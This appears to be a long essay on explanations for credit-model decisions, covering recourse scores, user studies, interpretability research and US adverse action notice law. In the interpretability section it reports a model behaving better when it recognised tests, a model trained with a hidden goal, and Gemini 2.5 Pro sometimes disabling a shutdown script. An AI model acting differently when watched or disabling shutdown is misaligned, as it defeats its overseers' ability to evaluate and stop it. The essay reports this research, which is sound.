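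The table shows what refused applicants in the HELOC data could do. The last column gives AUC, which measures how well a model ranks good borrowers above bad ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | No recourse | One feature is enough | Several features must change | AUC on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.2% | 41.0% | 36.8% | 0.788 |
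| Random forest | 31.3% | 31.7% | 37.0% | 0.790 |
| XGBoost | 53.1% | 25.3% | 21.6% | 0.785 |

The three models predict repayment about equally well, but XGBoost leaves refused applicants without recourse more than twice as often as logistic regression. A bank using XGBoost could give many more people a route to approval by switching to logistic regression, with almost no loss of accuracy, which no explanation of the XGBoost model could achieve. On the other two datasets, the share without recourse ranged from 0.2% to 28.6%.

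For logistic regression on HELOC, 77.3% of SHAP explanations and 92.7% of LIME explanations listed no responsive feature. Leaving out features that nobody can change reduced these figures only to 70.3% and 76.8%.

These percentages understate how well SHAP chooses features. For 59.0% of the refused applicants, no change to a single feature would have led to approval, so no method could have listed a responsive feature. Among the other 41.0%, SHAP listed at least one responsive feature for slightly more than half, and LIME for fewer than one in five. Much of the problem therefore comes from giving a list of separate reasons to people who could not be helped by any such list.

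Explanations based on responsiveness scores contained only responsive features because the method listed no others. It produced explanations only for the 41.0% of people who had such a feature, and no applicant saw any of them. The score is a formal proxy for usefulness, and it depends on fidelity to the model, because it would be worthless if changing the listed features did not alter the model's output.

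Who counts as having recourse also depends on the rules about what can change. Cheon and colleagues describe their rules as indisputable and treat the resulting scores as upper limits, since real people face further obstacles. But some of the rules seem too strict. In the German data, the rules fix the size and length of the loan, although an applicant could ask for a smaller loan. In the HELOC data, they fix an outside estimate of the applicant's credit risk, although paying down debt might improve it. Some people counted as having no recourse may therefore have it.

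### When only a lower income would help

An applicant who learns that income was a reason for his refusal will naturally try to earn more. Cheon and colleagues separately tested whether that would work, using an XGBoost model and 23,459 refused applicants from the Give Me Some Credit dataset. SHAP listed monthly income in 48.1% of its explanations, and changing income could have led to approval in 20.6% of those. In 10.7% of cases, only a lower income would have led to approval, though they do not specify whether this is a share of all the explanations that listed income or only of those where changing it could have led to approval. One applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get a loan only by earning at least 581 less.

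Another applicant was using 99% of his available credit. Cutting this to 66% would have got him a loan, but cutting it to 55% would not. Fewer than 7% of SHAP and LIME explanations listed even one responsive feature that worked in the direction most people would expect and kept working for every change past some threshold.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warned that short lists of features can mislead people if the model is not monotonic, meaning that increasing a normally favorable feature does not always help. But they thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would learn, or be allowed to learn, to give higher scores to lower incomes. The XGBoost result shows that a standard algorithm can learn this from public data if nobody prevents it. It does not show that lenders use such models, and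 a lender can rule out the pattern by requiring that the score never fall as income rises.

### Equal weights for unequal changes

The basic responsiveness score gives every feasible change the same weight, however unlikely. In the income test, the rules allowed any monthly income from 0 to 3,008,750. Suppose an applicant earns 4,000 a month. His income score is 99.9% if the model would approve him at any income above 4,500, and still 98.7% if he needs more than 40,000. A lender that used these scores would treat a modest raise and a tenfold one as almost equally promising.

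The wide range also casts doubt on some of the lower-income cases. Cheon and colleagues sampled 500 points for each feature. If they spread these evenly over the whole range, as their method specifies, the points would be about 6,000 apart on average and would usually miss a narrow band of approval, such as one between 4,500 and 6,000. Some people who seemed to need a pay cut might therefore have been approved with a small raise.

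To find the smallest change that would alter the outcome, counterfactual methods need a common scale for unlike features, and they usually take it from the spread of values in the training data. As Barocas and colleagues point out, a year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income on a scale based on one lender's data, but $10,000 on a scale based on a competitor's. The two lenders could then give the same person different explanations, and neither scale necessarily reflects how hard the changes would be for that person. The responsiveness score avoids this comparison because it judges each feature within its own range, but someone still has to choose the range.

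### What a change costs

The obvious remedy is to weight changes by how hard they are. Cheon and colleagues propose a version of their score that adds up the difficulty of all the successful changes to a feature, and they suggest listing the features with the lowest totals. But a feature with 20 successful changes, each with a difficulty of 1, would total 20 and look worse than a feature whose only successful change has a difficulty of 10. The difficulty of the easiest successful change would be a better guide for someone who knows which change to make.

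Recourse methods seem to give more sensible advice when they consider how difficult each change would be for the person. In *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), annotators imagined themselves as 100 synthetic people with stated preferences. They judged 60% of the recommendations from a method that considered difficulty reasonable, compared with 33% from a standard method. But real applicants do not arrive with a list of preferences, and the difficulty of a change varies greatly between them. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who could qualify for credit either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job for another six months. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, he might as well wait, but if he needs credit now and can move straight to a better-paid job, he needs to know that a higher income would qualify him.

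A lender could tailor its advice to an applicant if it knew about their health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's privacy to respect their choices. Lenders could instead offer several options or an interactive tool and let applicants choose. However, someone might be able to reconstruct the model from enough of the tool's answers, so lenders have a reason to limit the tool.

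Even well-chosen advice may be hardest to follow for the people who need it most. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) quotes a warning by Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano that disadvantaged people may need recourse most often but have the least time, money, energy and social connections to pursue it. Others may unfairly blame them when they don't follow the advice.

### Changes that affect each other

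Applicants change their features by changing their lives. Barocas and colleagues illustrate this with income and length of employment. Suppose a bank scores applicants by adding their income in thousands of dollars to twice their years in their current job, and requires a score of at least 60. One applicant earns $50,000 and has been in her job for three years, so she scores 56. The bank accurately tells her that she would have qualified with $4,000 more in income.

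She finds a new job that pays $55,000. Her length of employment falls to zero, her total falls to 55 and the bank refuses her again. If she had stayed for another year and received a raise of only $2,000, her total would have reached 60. The explanation described the model correctly but left out that she needed to stay in the same job.

The responsiveness score can allow for this if the researcher's rules include the effect of a job change. However, Cheon and colleagues study only effects that are certain, and they acknowledge that causal assumptions about individuals are hard to verify. They also propose a stricter score that measures how often a change would work in the worst case, if other features shifted slightly at the same time.

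When people must change several features, changes that are feasible separately may not be feasible together. An applicant might be able to work longer hours or take a course that improves their job prospects, but not both. Some of the 36.8% of refused HELOC applicants who needed joint changes under logistic regression may therefore have no practical recourse.

The advice may also conflict with goals outside the application. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to change jobs for better health insurance and would be worse off if she stayed in her job to improve her employment record. They add that lenders also set interest rates, so a lender could explain how to qualify for an expensive loan without mentioning how to get a cheaper one. Because choosing the advice gives lenders this power, Barocas and colleagues suggest requiring them to disclose how they generate explanations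 and considering a legal duty to act in applicants' interests. They also note that advice about the easiest changes can hide that a decision depends on characteristics such as race.

### Advice that stops working

The advice may be out of date by the time an applicant has followed it. Barocas and colleagues report a proposal by Sandra Wachter and others that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. If the applicant makes the recommended change, the lender would have to approve them even if it has since replaced the model. This would protect applicants, but the lender would bear the cost of lending on terms it no longer thinks safe.

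Advice can fail even when the model stays the same. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that paying down debt can take months and earning a degree can take years, and that inflation and other trends alter the person's circumstances in the meantime. In their simulations, recommendations failed more often as these trends grew stronger, even when they came from methods meant to withstand uncertainty. Their own method is designed to find actions that will still work by the time the person completes them, but it needs a good forecast of how conditions will change.

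Advice can also stop working because many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model treats a master's degree and heavy activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as signs of a good programmer. A degree helps make someone a better programmer, but GitHub activity is mostly a result of being one, and software can fake it. If many rejected applicants respond to advice by inflating their activity, activity will no longer indicate skill. The company will then retrain its model, and the applicants will have wasted their effort.

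The study compares three methods that look for different things:

| Method | What it looks for | Advice if faking activity is cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | The closest version of the applicant's data that the model accepts | More GitHub activity |
| Causal recourse | The cheapest action that will probably satisfy the model, including knock-on effects | More GitHub activity |
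| Improvement-focused recourse | The cheapest action that will probably make the applicant qualified | A master's degree |

In a simulation based on college admissions data, acceptance rates for people who had followed the first two kinds of advice fell by nearly 80% when the college updated its model, but rates for those who had followed improvement-focused advice did not change. König and colleagues deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the first two methods always advised people to change effects, which left them vulnerable to the update. The size of the fall is a poor guide to what would happen in lending, but the same mechanism could operate wherever many people follow the same advice.

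### Better scores without better borrowers

The responsiveness score has the same weakness as the first two methods, because it counts changes that alter the model's decision whether or not they make anyone more likely to repay. Cheon and colleagues show an explanation for one refused applicant in which the only responsive features are monthly income and having multiple credit lines. Having multiple credit lines scores 1, which means that any feasible change to it would bring approval. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same action, opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score, as its example of gaming the system.

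Avasarala and colleagues assume that each action can separately affect the features the model uses and the person's true ability to repay. Gaming changes the features but not the ability to repay. They train a model, work out how applicants would respond to its advice, retrain it on the altered data and repeat until the model stops changing. On a partly synthetic loan dataset and on data from 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, the resulting models performed better when applicants responded than a model trained as if nobody would. The advantage grew as the responses became stronger.

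The experiments show that the method can work when the causes are known, but finding the causes is the hard part. Avasarala and colleagues assumed that the lender knows how every feature affects the other features and an applicant's ability to repay. They also simulated the applicants' responses, and in the Taiwanese data they used another model's scores in place of actual repayment.

Ruling out gaming can protect applicants as well as lenders. Someone who opens extra accounts, gets a loan and then defaults has achieved recourse but may be worse off. But a model can also underrate someone who was always able to repay. If he has to open a pointless account to get a fair result, doing so helps him and costs the bank nothing. The responsiveness score cannot distinguish between these two people.

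### What people need in order to act

Barocas and colleagues called for research into what people actually do with explanations. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) approached this question by interviewing nine doctors and five computer science teachers for an average of 72 minutes each. The doctors imagined using an AI system to choose a drug dose, and the teachers imagined using one to place students in courses. Each participant saw a mock-up of the system and described what they would do and what information they would need.

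The researchers identified 12 kinds of information and 60 actions. Thirteen of the actions were within the system, such as opening a patient's record, and 17 were outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist. The other 30 were mental actions, such as recognising an option or setting a new goal. Participants mentioned mental actions 2,190 times, actions outside the system 270 times and actions within it 200 times.

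Much of the information participants wanted was not about the model's reasoning. They most often mentioned material from sources they already trusted, such as medical guidelines or state teaching standards, which they could compare with the system's output. They also wanted to know who had built the system, what colleagues had done with similar recommendations and how a decision would affect patients or students. Information about how to get help or report a mistake led to the most actions outside the system. Participants also needed to know how long a response would take, and one doctor wanted answers to medical questions within about 20 minutes.

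Some participants wanted to know how different inputs would change the output, which recourse methods can show them. But one teacher, told that a system was 95% accurate, wondered how many of the other 5% would know how to correct the error or be able to do so. Anne, the applicant whose form contained transposed digits, would be among that 5%. She needs to see the figure the bank used and know whom to contact, and a list of responsive features would not include either piece of information.

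Mansi and colleagues call their study formative, and it is weak evidence about lending. The participants were professionals making decisions about other people, and none was a refused applicant. They also described what they would do in an imagined situation, and they might act differently in a real one.

The broad definition of action is also a problem because the researchers counted trusting the system more as an action, which was all one doctor could think to do with information about the model's variables. By this standard, the random heatmaps in the hotel-review experiment were actionable, since they also increased trust. A lender that wanted to know whether its explanations provide recourse would need a narrower measure, such as how many refused applicants made a recommended change, reapplied, got a loan and repaid it.

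## Explanations that give understanding

An applicant who follows good advice may get a loan without learning how the model works. If his circumstances change, he will need new advice, whereas someone who understood the model could work out what to do.

Understanding a system, in a sense that researchers can test, means being able to predict its output in new cases, say what would change that output and recognise where the system is likely to be wrong. A loan officer who understands the bank's model can predict its decision on an application before she sees it, and she knows which changes to the application would reverse that decision. If the model is often wrong about seasonal workers, she knows to check their applications more closely. These abilities come in degrees, and a person can understand one decision without understanding the model as a whole.

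People can feel that they understand a system without understanding it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which inadequate explanations of single decisions gave people an illusion of understanding. Participants rated their own understanding lower after taking a test of what they knew about the system.

### Whether a false account can give understanding

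Rudin objected to surrogate models because they must be wrong about some cases. Several philosophers reply that scientists often gain understanding from false accounts. For example, the ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but students who learn it can predict the pressure of most everyday gases. They also learn that the size of molecules and the attraction between them hardly matter under ordinary conditions.

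The philosopher Will Fleisher extends this defence to explainable AI. He compares its simplified models to idealised scientific models, which can help people understand a complex system partly because they leave things out or distort them. Páez, who gave the subway map example, adds that explanations of many machine-learning models cannot be strictly true. Guo and colleagues cite him for the view that formal properties such as fidelity are neither necessary nor sufficient to improve understanding. Emily Sullivan, also a philosopher, agrees that falsehood in itself is not the problem, but she wants researchers to separate useful idealisations from deceptive ones. She argues that leading attribution and counterfactual methods are prone to the deceptive kind.

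The earlier credit model shows how much the choice of simplification matters. An applicant's refusal score rises by 0.6 if he has a missed payment, a debt in collection or both, and by another 0.3 if he has a short credit history. The bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. One simplified account is that the bank refuses everyone with a missed payment or a debt in collection, and that credit history makes no difference. Another is that each problem adds 0.3, which an applicant with all three might conclude from SHAP's equal attributions. Both accounts are false, and the table shows what they predict for an applicant who fixes two of his three problems.

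| Problem that remains | Actual score | Actual decision | "Credit history makes no difference" | "Each problem adds 0.3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.6 | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| Debt in collection | 0.6 | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| Short credit history | 0.3 | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The account that ignores credit history predicts the right decision for every possible applicant, because a short history never changes the decision. The account that treats the problems equally gives the correct total for an applicant who has all three, but if he relied on it, he could fix two of them and still be refused.

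Even the better simplification would mislead an applicant whose interest rate depended on his score, and it would get some decisions wrong if the bank lowered its limit to 0.25. Whether a falsehood is harmless therefore depends on which questions its recipient later uses it to answer. People can gain understanding from a false account, but its writer needs a more accurate one to know which falsehoods are harmless.

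Understanding a model is also different from understanding the thing it predicts. Sullivan argues that a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon is a bigger obstacle to learning about the world from machine learning than the model's complexity. A loan officer could learn exactly how the bank's model treats short credit histories and still not know whether short histories have anything to do with people's ability to repay.

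### Predicting a system and working with it

The easiest way to find out whether people understand a system is to ask them. Researchers can also have them predict its outputs, or give them a task in which understanding should help. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, tested whether results from the easier methods carry over to real decisions.

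Participants saw 24 pictures of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients in each meal, and it was wrong about a quarter of the time. Participants also saw explanations, which either showed four meals that the AI treated as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

Two experiments compared AI explanations that showed similar meals with explanations that listed ingredients. In one, 183 people learned each meal's true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, participants saw the AI's recommendation and decided whether the meal's fat content was above a limit. People who predicted the AI's answers preferred and trusted the similar meals more. People who made their own decisions preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, although they recognised the AI's mistakes better when they saw similar meals. For example,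 participants could notice that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce by comparing the pictures.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the prediction task forces people to study the explanation. Someone making a decision can ignore it, and people tend to avoid mental effort. Even asking participants to think aloud, as the researchers did in a third study, may have made them try harder than usual.

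Prediction tests can also give credit for the wrong knowledge. Participants in the prediction experiment knew the correct answers, so someone who ignored the explanations and assumed the AI was always right would have correctly predicted 18 of its 24 answers. Only the other six could show whether a participant knew anything about how the AI went wrong. Similarly, a loan officer who is good at judging applicants will often agree with a good model without understanding it.

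These experiments show that the explanation people favour when studying a system may not be the one they favour, or the one that helps them most, when making a decision. They do not show that prediction is a bad test of understanding. The decision test is more relevant to a loan officer with many applications to decide, while the prediction test is closer to the work of an engineer or examiner who studies the model.

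### Explanations that inform no one

Newer evidence supports the warning about asking people. Placebic explanations, which Langer studied in the 1970s, look like explanations but contain no new information. Shymanski and colleagues used them to test whether people's satisfaction ratings differ between informative explanations and empty ones.

They recruited 189 people online and divided them equally into three groups. Participants chose the ages at which imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. They knew each person's age, lifespan, marital status and basic benefit amount. They practised on 10 scenarios and saw the best ages after each answer.

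One group received no other help. Another received placebic explanations, such as a statement that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. The third group received explanations that gave a reason, for instance that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. The study calls these explanations "actionable", but they differ from the placebic ones by conveying new information about how the answer was reached. Everyone then worked through 10 new scenarios without explanations, with a bonus for accuracy.

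| Group | Average error in practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
| Placebic explanation | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| Informative explanation | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

People given informative explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than people given placebic ones. They earned significantly larger bonuses than people given no explanation, but the difference in average error between these two groups could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.07). The placebic explanations did not help, and the average errors of the placebic and no-explanation groups were statistically equivalent to within half a year.

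Satisfaction ratings did not reflect this difference. The two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants rated the informative explanations slightly higher for helping them understand, but the result was too uncertain to show either a difference or equivalence.

However, the ratings gave some indication of who had learned the task, though much less of which explanations had helped them learn it. People who made smaller errors tended to rate the practice session higher (a correlation of −0.39 between rating and error) and the explanations as more helpful (−0.32). Shymanski and colleagues suggest that people felt better about the explanations when they were doing well, regardless of the explanations' content.

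Random heatmaps helped people judge hotel reviews, probably by increasing their trust in an accurate model whose predictions they could see. In the pension test, participants no longer had the AI, so they could do better only if they had learned something. This makes it a much better test of understanding than the hotel review task.

The study still covers only part of what understanding involves. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and the answers came from an ordinary pension calculator, not a model trained on data. The study treated those answers as correct, so participants could not show whether they would recognise the calculator's failures. They also learned as much about pensions as about the calculator. Even the best group missed the ideal age by two and a half years on average, so a few sentences of good explanation gave them only a modest grasp of the subject.

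### Judging research into a network's internals

A similar dispute divides researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of neural networks. Many of them hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks by working out what each part does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up that goal and decided to measure its progress on practical tasks instead.

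The team was partly reacting to its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often describe these features in words. The team judged its progress by how accurately a limited number of features could reconstruct the original activity, which is close to a measure of fidelity. But nobody knew how small the error had to be, or what a smaller error would allow anyone to do.

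The team learned more from practical tests. It had expected classifiers built from these features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. The features were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals of whether a model can recall facts about a particular person or place.

Google DeepMind is ultimately concerned with the safety of future AI systems. Nobody can study those systems yet, so it looks for practical tasks on current models that would show progress towards making future ones safe. It calls these "proxy tasks", but they are different from the prediction exercise that Buçinca and colleagues criticised.

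Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developers did not want) had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

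Google DeepMind notes that the researchers achieved this with a very incomplete understanding of the model. But it adds that the direction might have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts that this happened, but the 8% figure is useful only if researchers can rule it out. To do that, they need to know something about what the direction represents, so they still need an accurate account of the model despite their practical success.

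A proxy task can also test understanding directly. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues to discover it. Another test is to use an explanation to predict what a change will do, and then make the change. Researchers did this after finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it had conflicting instructions and sometimes put the maths first. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They did not need to look inside the network to identify what would change its behaviour.

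Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a more general standard. They call research on a model's workings actionable if its insights lead people to take decisions that they would not otherwise have taken, for purposes beyond interpretability itself. They judge this by concreteness, which is how precisely the research specifies an action, and validation, which is how well evidence shows that the action works. Their examples include the following:

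| Research | Concreteness | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| The finding that some layers of a language model act like a memory that stores values under keys | Low | Low |
| Proposed ways to verify scientific models so that people can trust their predictions | High | Low |
| Methods that use the finding about memory to edit what a model has learned | High | High |

They also ask researchers to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives. On the AxBench benchmark, prompting or fine-tuning a language model (training it a little further) often controlled its behaviour better than methods that worked on its internals. Comparing internal methods only with one another would not have shown this. Producing useful work is hard even for researchers who aim to do so. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was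 not actionable enough.

Orgad and colleagues still care about fidelity. One of their tests is whether changing the components named in an explanation has the predicted effect and leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. If someone claims to have found the part of a language model that compares items when the model sorts a list, they should be able to alter that part and make two particular items swap places. This tests the second ability in the definition of understanding, knowing what would change an output.

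In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh worries that task performance will become the only progress anyone recognises. A method can improve a score without teaching researchers anything about the model, or reveal something important without beating a simple alternative. The danger is real if the task is only to control the model. It is much smaller if researchers must also predict the results of changes they have not yet tried, because reliable predictions require some knowledge of how the model behaves.

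### What a concrete task has to specify

In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman objects that neither proposal precisely defines what a concrete task is. Suppose researchers ask whether an explanation helps an auditor detect that a model was trained on toxic comments. The result depends on what else the auditor sees, how common such training is and how the researchers score her answers. Unless they specify these things, they cannot calculate how well she could have done.

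She also says that many user studies tell participants to pursue one goal, or don't tell them which goal to pursue, and then judge them by another. If a bank tells loan officers to avoid defaults but researchers score them on overall accuracy, an officer who refuses borderline applicants will seem to have misunderstood the model.

Guo and colleagues tried the framework on the toxic-comments example. They trained two small language models, one on toxic comments and one on non-toxic comments. For each test, they picked one of the models at random and had it continue a piece of text. The auditor had to work out which model had written the continuation. A sparse autoencoder supplied the most important features in each case, with descriptions in plain language.

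The auditor was Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model that had also written the feature descriptions, and no people took part. Showing the model one or two features did not change its accuracy. Three features raised its accuracy by 0.02, four by 0.03 and five by 0.04 (uncertainty range 0.03 to 0.05).

Three features contained nearly all the information relevant to the decision, so an ideal agent would gain almost nothing from the fourth and fifth. These extra features still helped the stand-in auditor, which fits the idea that explanations help imperfect decision-makers by making information easier to use. Guo and colleagues conclude that the auditor was failing to extract much of the information it had, and that training might help more than adding further features.

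But the instructions to the auditor may account for some of the shortfall. The researchers asked whether the model was "toxic/harmful", but scored the answers by whether it had been trained on toxic comments. A model trained on such comments can produce a harmless sentence, so the auditor might reasonably have answered "no". The researchers also didn't tell the auditor how often each model would appear. Hullman warns about this kind of mismatch. The experiment shows how to separate the information in an explanation from the use someone makes of it, but it is weak evidence about how people would perform.

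Hullman suggests asking participants for their beliefs as well as their decisions. An auditor could state the probability that the model was trained on toxic comments and then choose whether to flag it. If her probabilities are inaccurate, she is not getting the information from the explanation. If they are accurate but her choices are poor, she is failing to apply it. The stand-in auditor answered only "yes" or "no", so we cannot tell these problems apart from its results.

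Decision theory helps less with unexpected discoveries, the use for which Google DeepMind found sparse autoencoders most valuable. Researchers can define a task to check a discovery once someone has made it, but decision theory does little to help them decide where to look.

### Understanding without a foreseeable use

David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, defends research that has no practical purpose (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). He recalls that Galileo impressed the Venetian Senate with a telescope that could reveal ships fifty miles away. The senators saw its military potential and doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed the telescope at the sky and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

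A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he hoped to learn whether the Earth went round the Sun. Bau agreed and revised his essay. The example therefore supports research with a clear question but no foreseeable use, which is narrower than research on whatever seems interesting.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a similar point about Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replies that most progress comes from more modest steps. Interpretability also has findings that proved useful later. One of them, that parts of a language model work like a memory, scored low on both concreteness and validation but led to methods for editing models. Rejecting all such work would have meant rejecting the basis of one of the field's practical successes. However, people remember the useful findings,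 and nobody has counted the ones that led to nothing.

Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and thinks some researchers should pursue it. But it believes too many already do, because they enjoy it. It advises researchers to explore freely for a limited period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for an objective test of their findings. Orgad and colleagues also say that exploratory work remains necessary and need not be useful immediately.

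Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks, partly because knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is actually happening. This argument appeals to usefulness, but for a wide range of future problems rather than one task chosen in advance. A reader comments in reply that nobody could hold a complete account of such a detailed system in their head. If so, researchers still have to choose what to leave out, which requires some idea of which questions will matter.

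The biopsy example shows why it is useful to be ready for many decisions. Suppose a patient has a 70% risk of disease. A biopsy again scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Three doctors believe the risk is 55%, 70% and 95% respectively, and each orders a biopsy if their estimate is higher than the score for skipping it. The table shows their expected scores.

| Score for skipping the biopsy | Doctor who believes 55% | Doctor who believes 70% | Doctor who believes 95% |
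|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

When skipping the biopsy scores 0.5, all three doctors do equally well, so a researcher who tested only this decision could not tell which doctor understood the patient's condition best. Only the doctor with the correct belief gets the highest possible score in every row. Guo and colleagues show that any decision problem can be used to score beliefs, but a score based on one decision rewards only as much accuracy as that decision requires.

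Understanding is therefore valuable mainly because it serves many later decisions, including ones nobody has specified yet. In Buchholz's chains of goals, it is an intermediate goal that can lead to many others. A bank that knows exactly how people will use an explanation should measure how well the explanation serves that use, and may find that a simple instruction works better than a lesson about the model. The case for understanding is stronger for engineers and examiners, who cannot list in advance all the problems they will have to solve.

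The benefit also depends on how long the knowledge stays accurate. If a bank retrains its model every few months, a loan officer's detailed knowledge of the old one may become useless or misleading. General knowledge, such as how credit models tend to treat applicants with little credit history, may still apply after several updates.

Some understanding may still be worth having for its own sake. Bau thinks researchers should use AI to investigate what thinking and meaning are, even if the answers have no practical use. The ninety-year-old who asks why the bank refused him may also deserve to know, although he has no further decision to make. Decision theory is compatible with both views, because whoever chooses what to score can value true beliefs in themselves. People would then disagree about how much to spend on knowledge that may never have a practical use.

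People on both sides of that disagreement should want the same kind of test, because satisfaction with an explanation is different from both understanding and the benefits of understanding. A bank could show loan officers a model's recommendations and explanations for several dozen applications. The officers would then work on new applications without either, predicting the model's decisions, saying which changes would reverse them and identifying cases where the model was likely to be wrong. Other officers would practise with the recommendations alone, so that the bank could tell how much officers had learned from the explanations.

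## What a credit denial notice must reveal about discrimination

A loan officer can learn how a model behaves from dozens of applications, but a refused applicant may get only one letter. In the United States, this letter is called an adverse action notice, and it must state the lender's principal reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 anti-discrimination law, requires the notice, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes those rules for most lenders.

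Congress wanted the notice to discourage discrimination as well as to help applicants. These aims can conflict because the reasons an applicant can act on may not be the ones that would show that a model discriminates.

### What lenders have to disclose

Lenders must notify people they refuse credit. Shanklin and colleagues add that lenders must also notify some existing customers whose terms they worsen or whose credit they decline to increase. Once a lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to reply. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that the lender can either state its reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them.

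Regulation B requires a lender to give specific reasons for denying credit. According to the passage in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, the lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may name only factors the system scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. It must name the real factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant will not see what it has to do with credit. If one fact triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

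Appendix C to the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, has sample forms that list common reasons for denying credit. If none of them matches the lender's actual reason, ticking the closest one is not enough. For example, a lender that looks only at bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

These rules set a minimum standard of fidelity but require little completeness. The CFPB doesn't set a number of reasons and considers more than four unlikely to help. Lenders also don't have to say how or why a factor counted against someone. They may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so an applicant may not even learn whether the period was too short or too long.

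Nor does the CFPB define "principal" with a single formula. It gives two acceptable methods for scoring systems. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. Suppose a lender requires 115 points and an applicant has 70:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
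|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 40 | 20 | 42 | 22 |
| Card balances | 15 | 30 | 15 | 26 | 11 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 20 | 10 | 28 | 18 |
| Income | 25 | 27 | 2 | 29 | 4 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method selects payment history and card balances, while the second selects payment history and length of credit history. Both notices are lawful. The applicant could pay down his cards this year, but building a longer credit history would take him much more time.

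Both methods assume that each factor adds its own points to the score. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so there are no separate points to compare. The CFPB accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar", but this similarity is hard to check when lenders cannot apply the official methods directly.

The CFPB issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 on notices for credit decisions made with complex algorithms. In 2022 it stated that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to these decisions. It withdrew the guidance in 2025. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, the withdrawal did not affect the Act or the official interpretation, which has no exception for models that are hard to explain.

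### Why Congress wanted lenders to give reasons

Cheon and colleagues list three purposes of the notice. It can reveal that a protected characteristic influenced the decision, that the lender relied on wrong information, or how the applicant could succeed next time.

The notice only partly serves the second purpose. Anne, whose application contained transposed digits, would know where to look if her notice named the right item. But the lender would not have to tell her which figure it had used, so she might assume it had the correct one.

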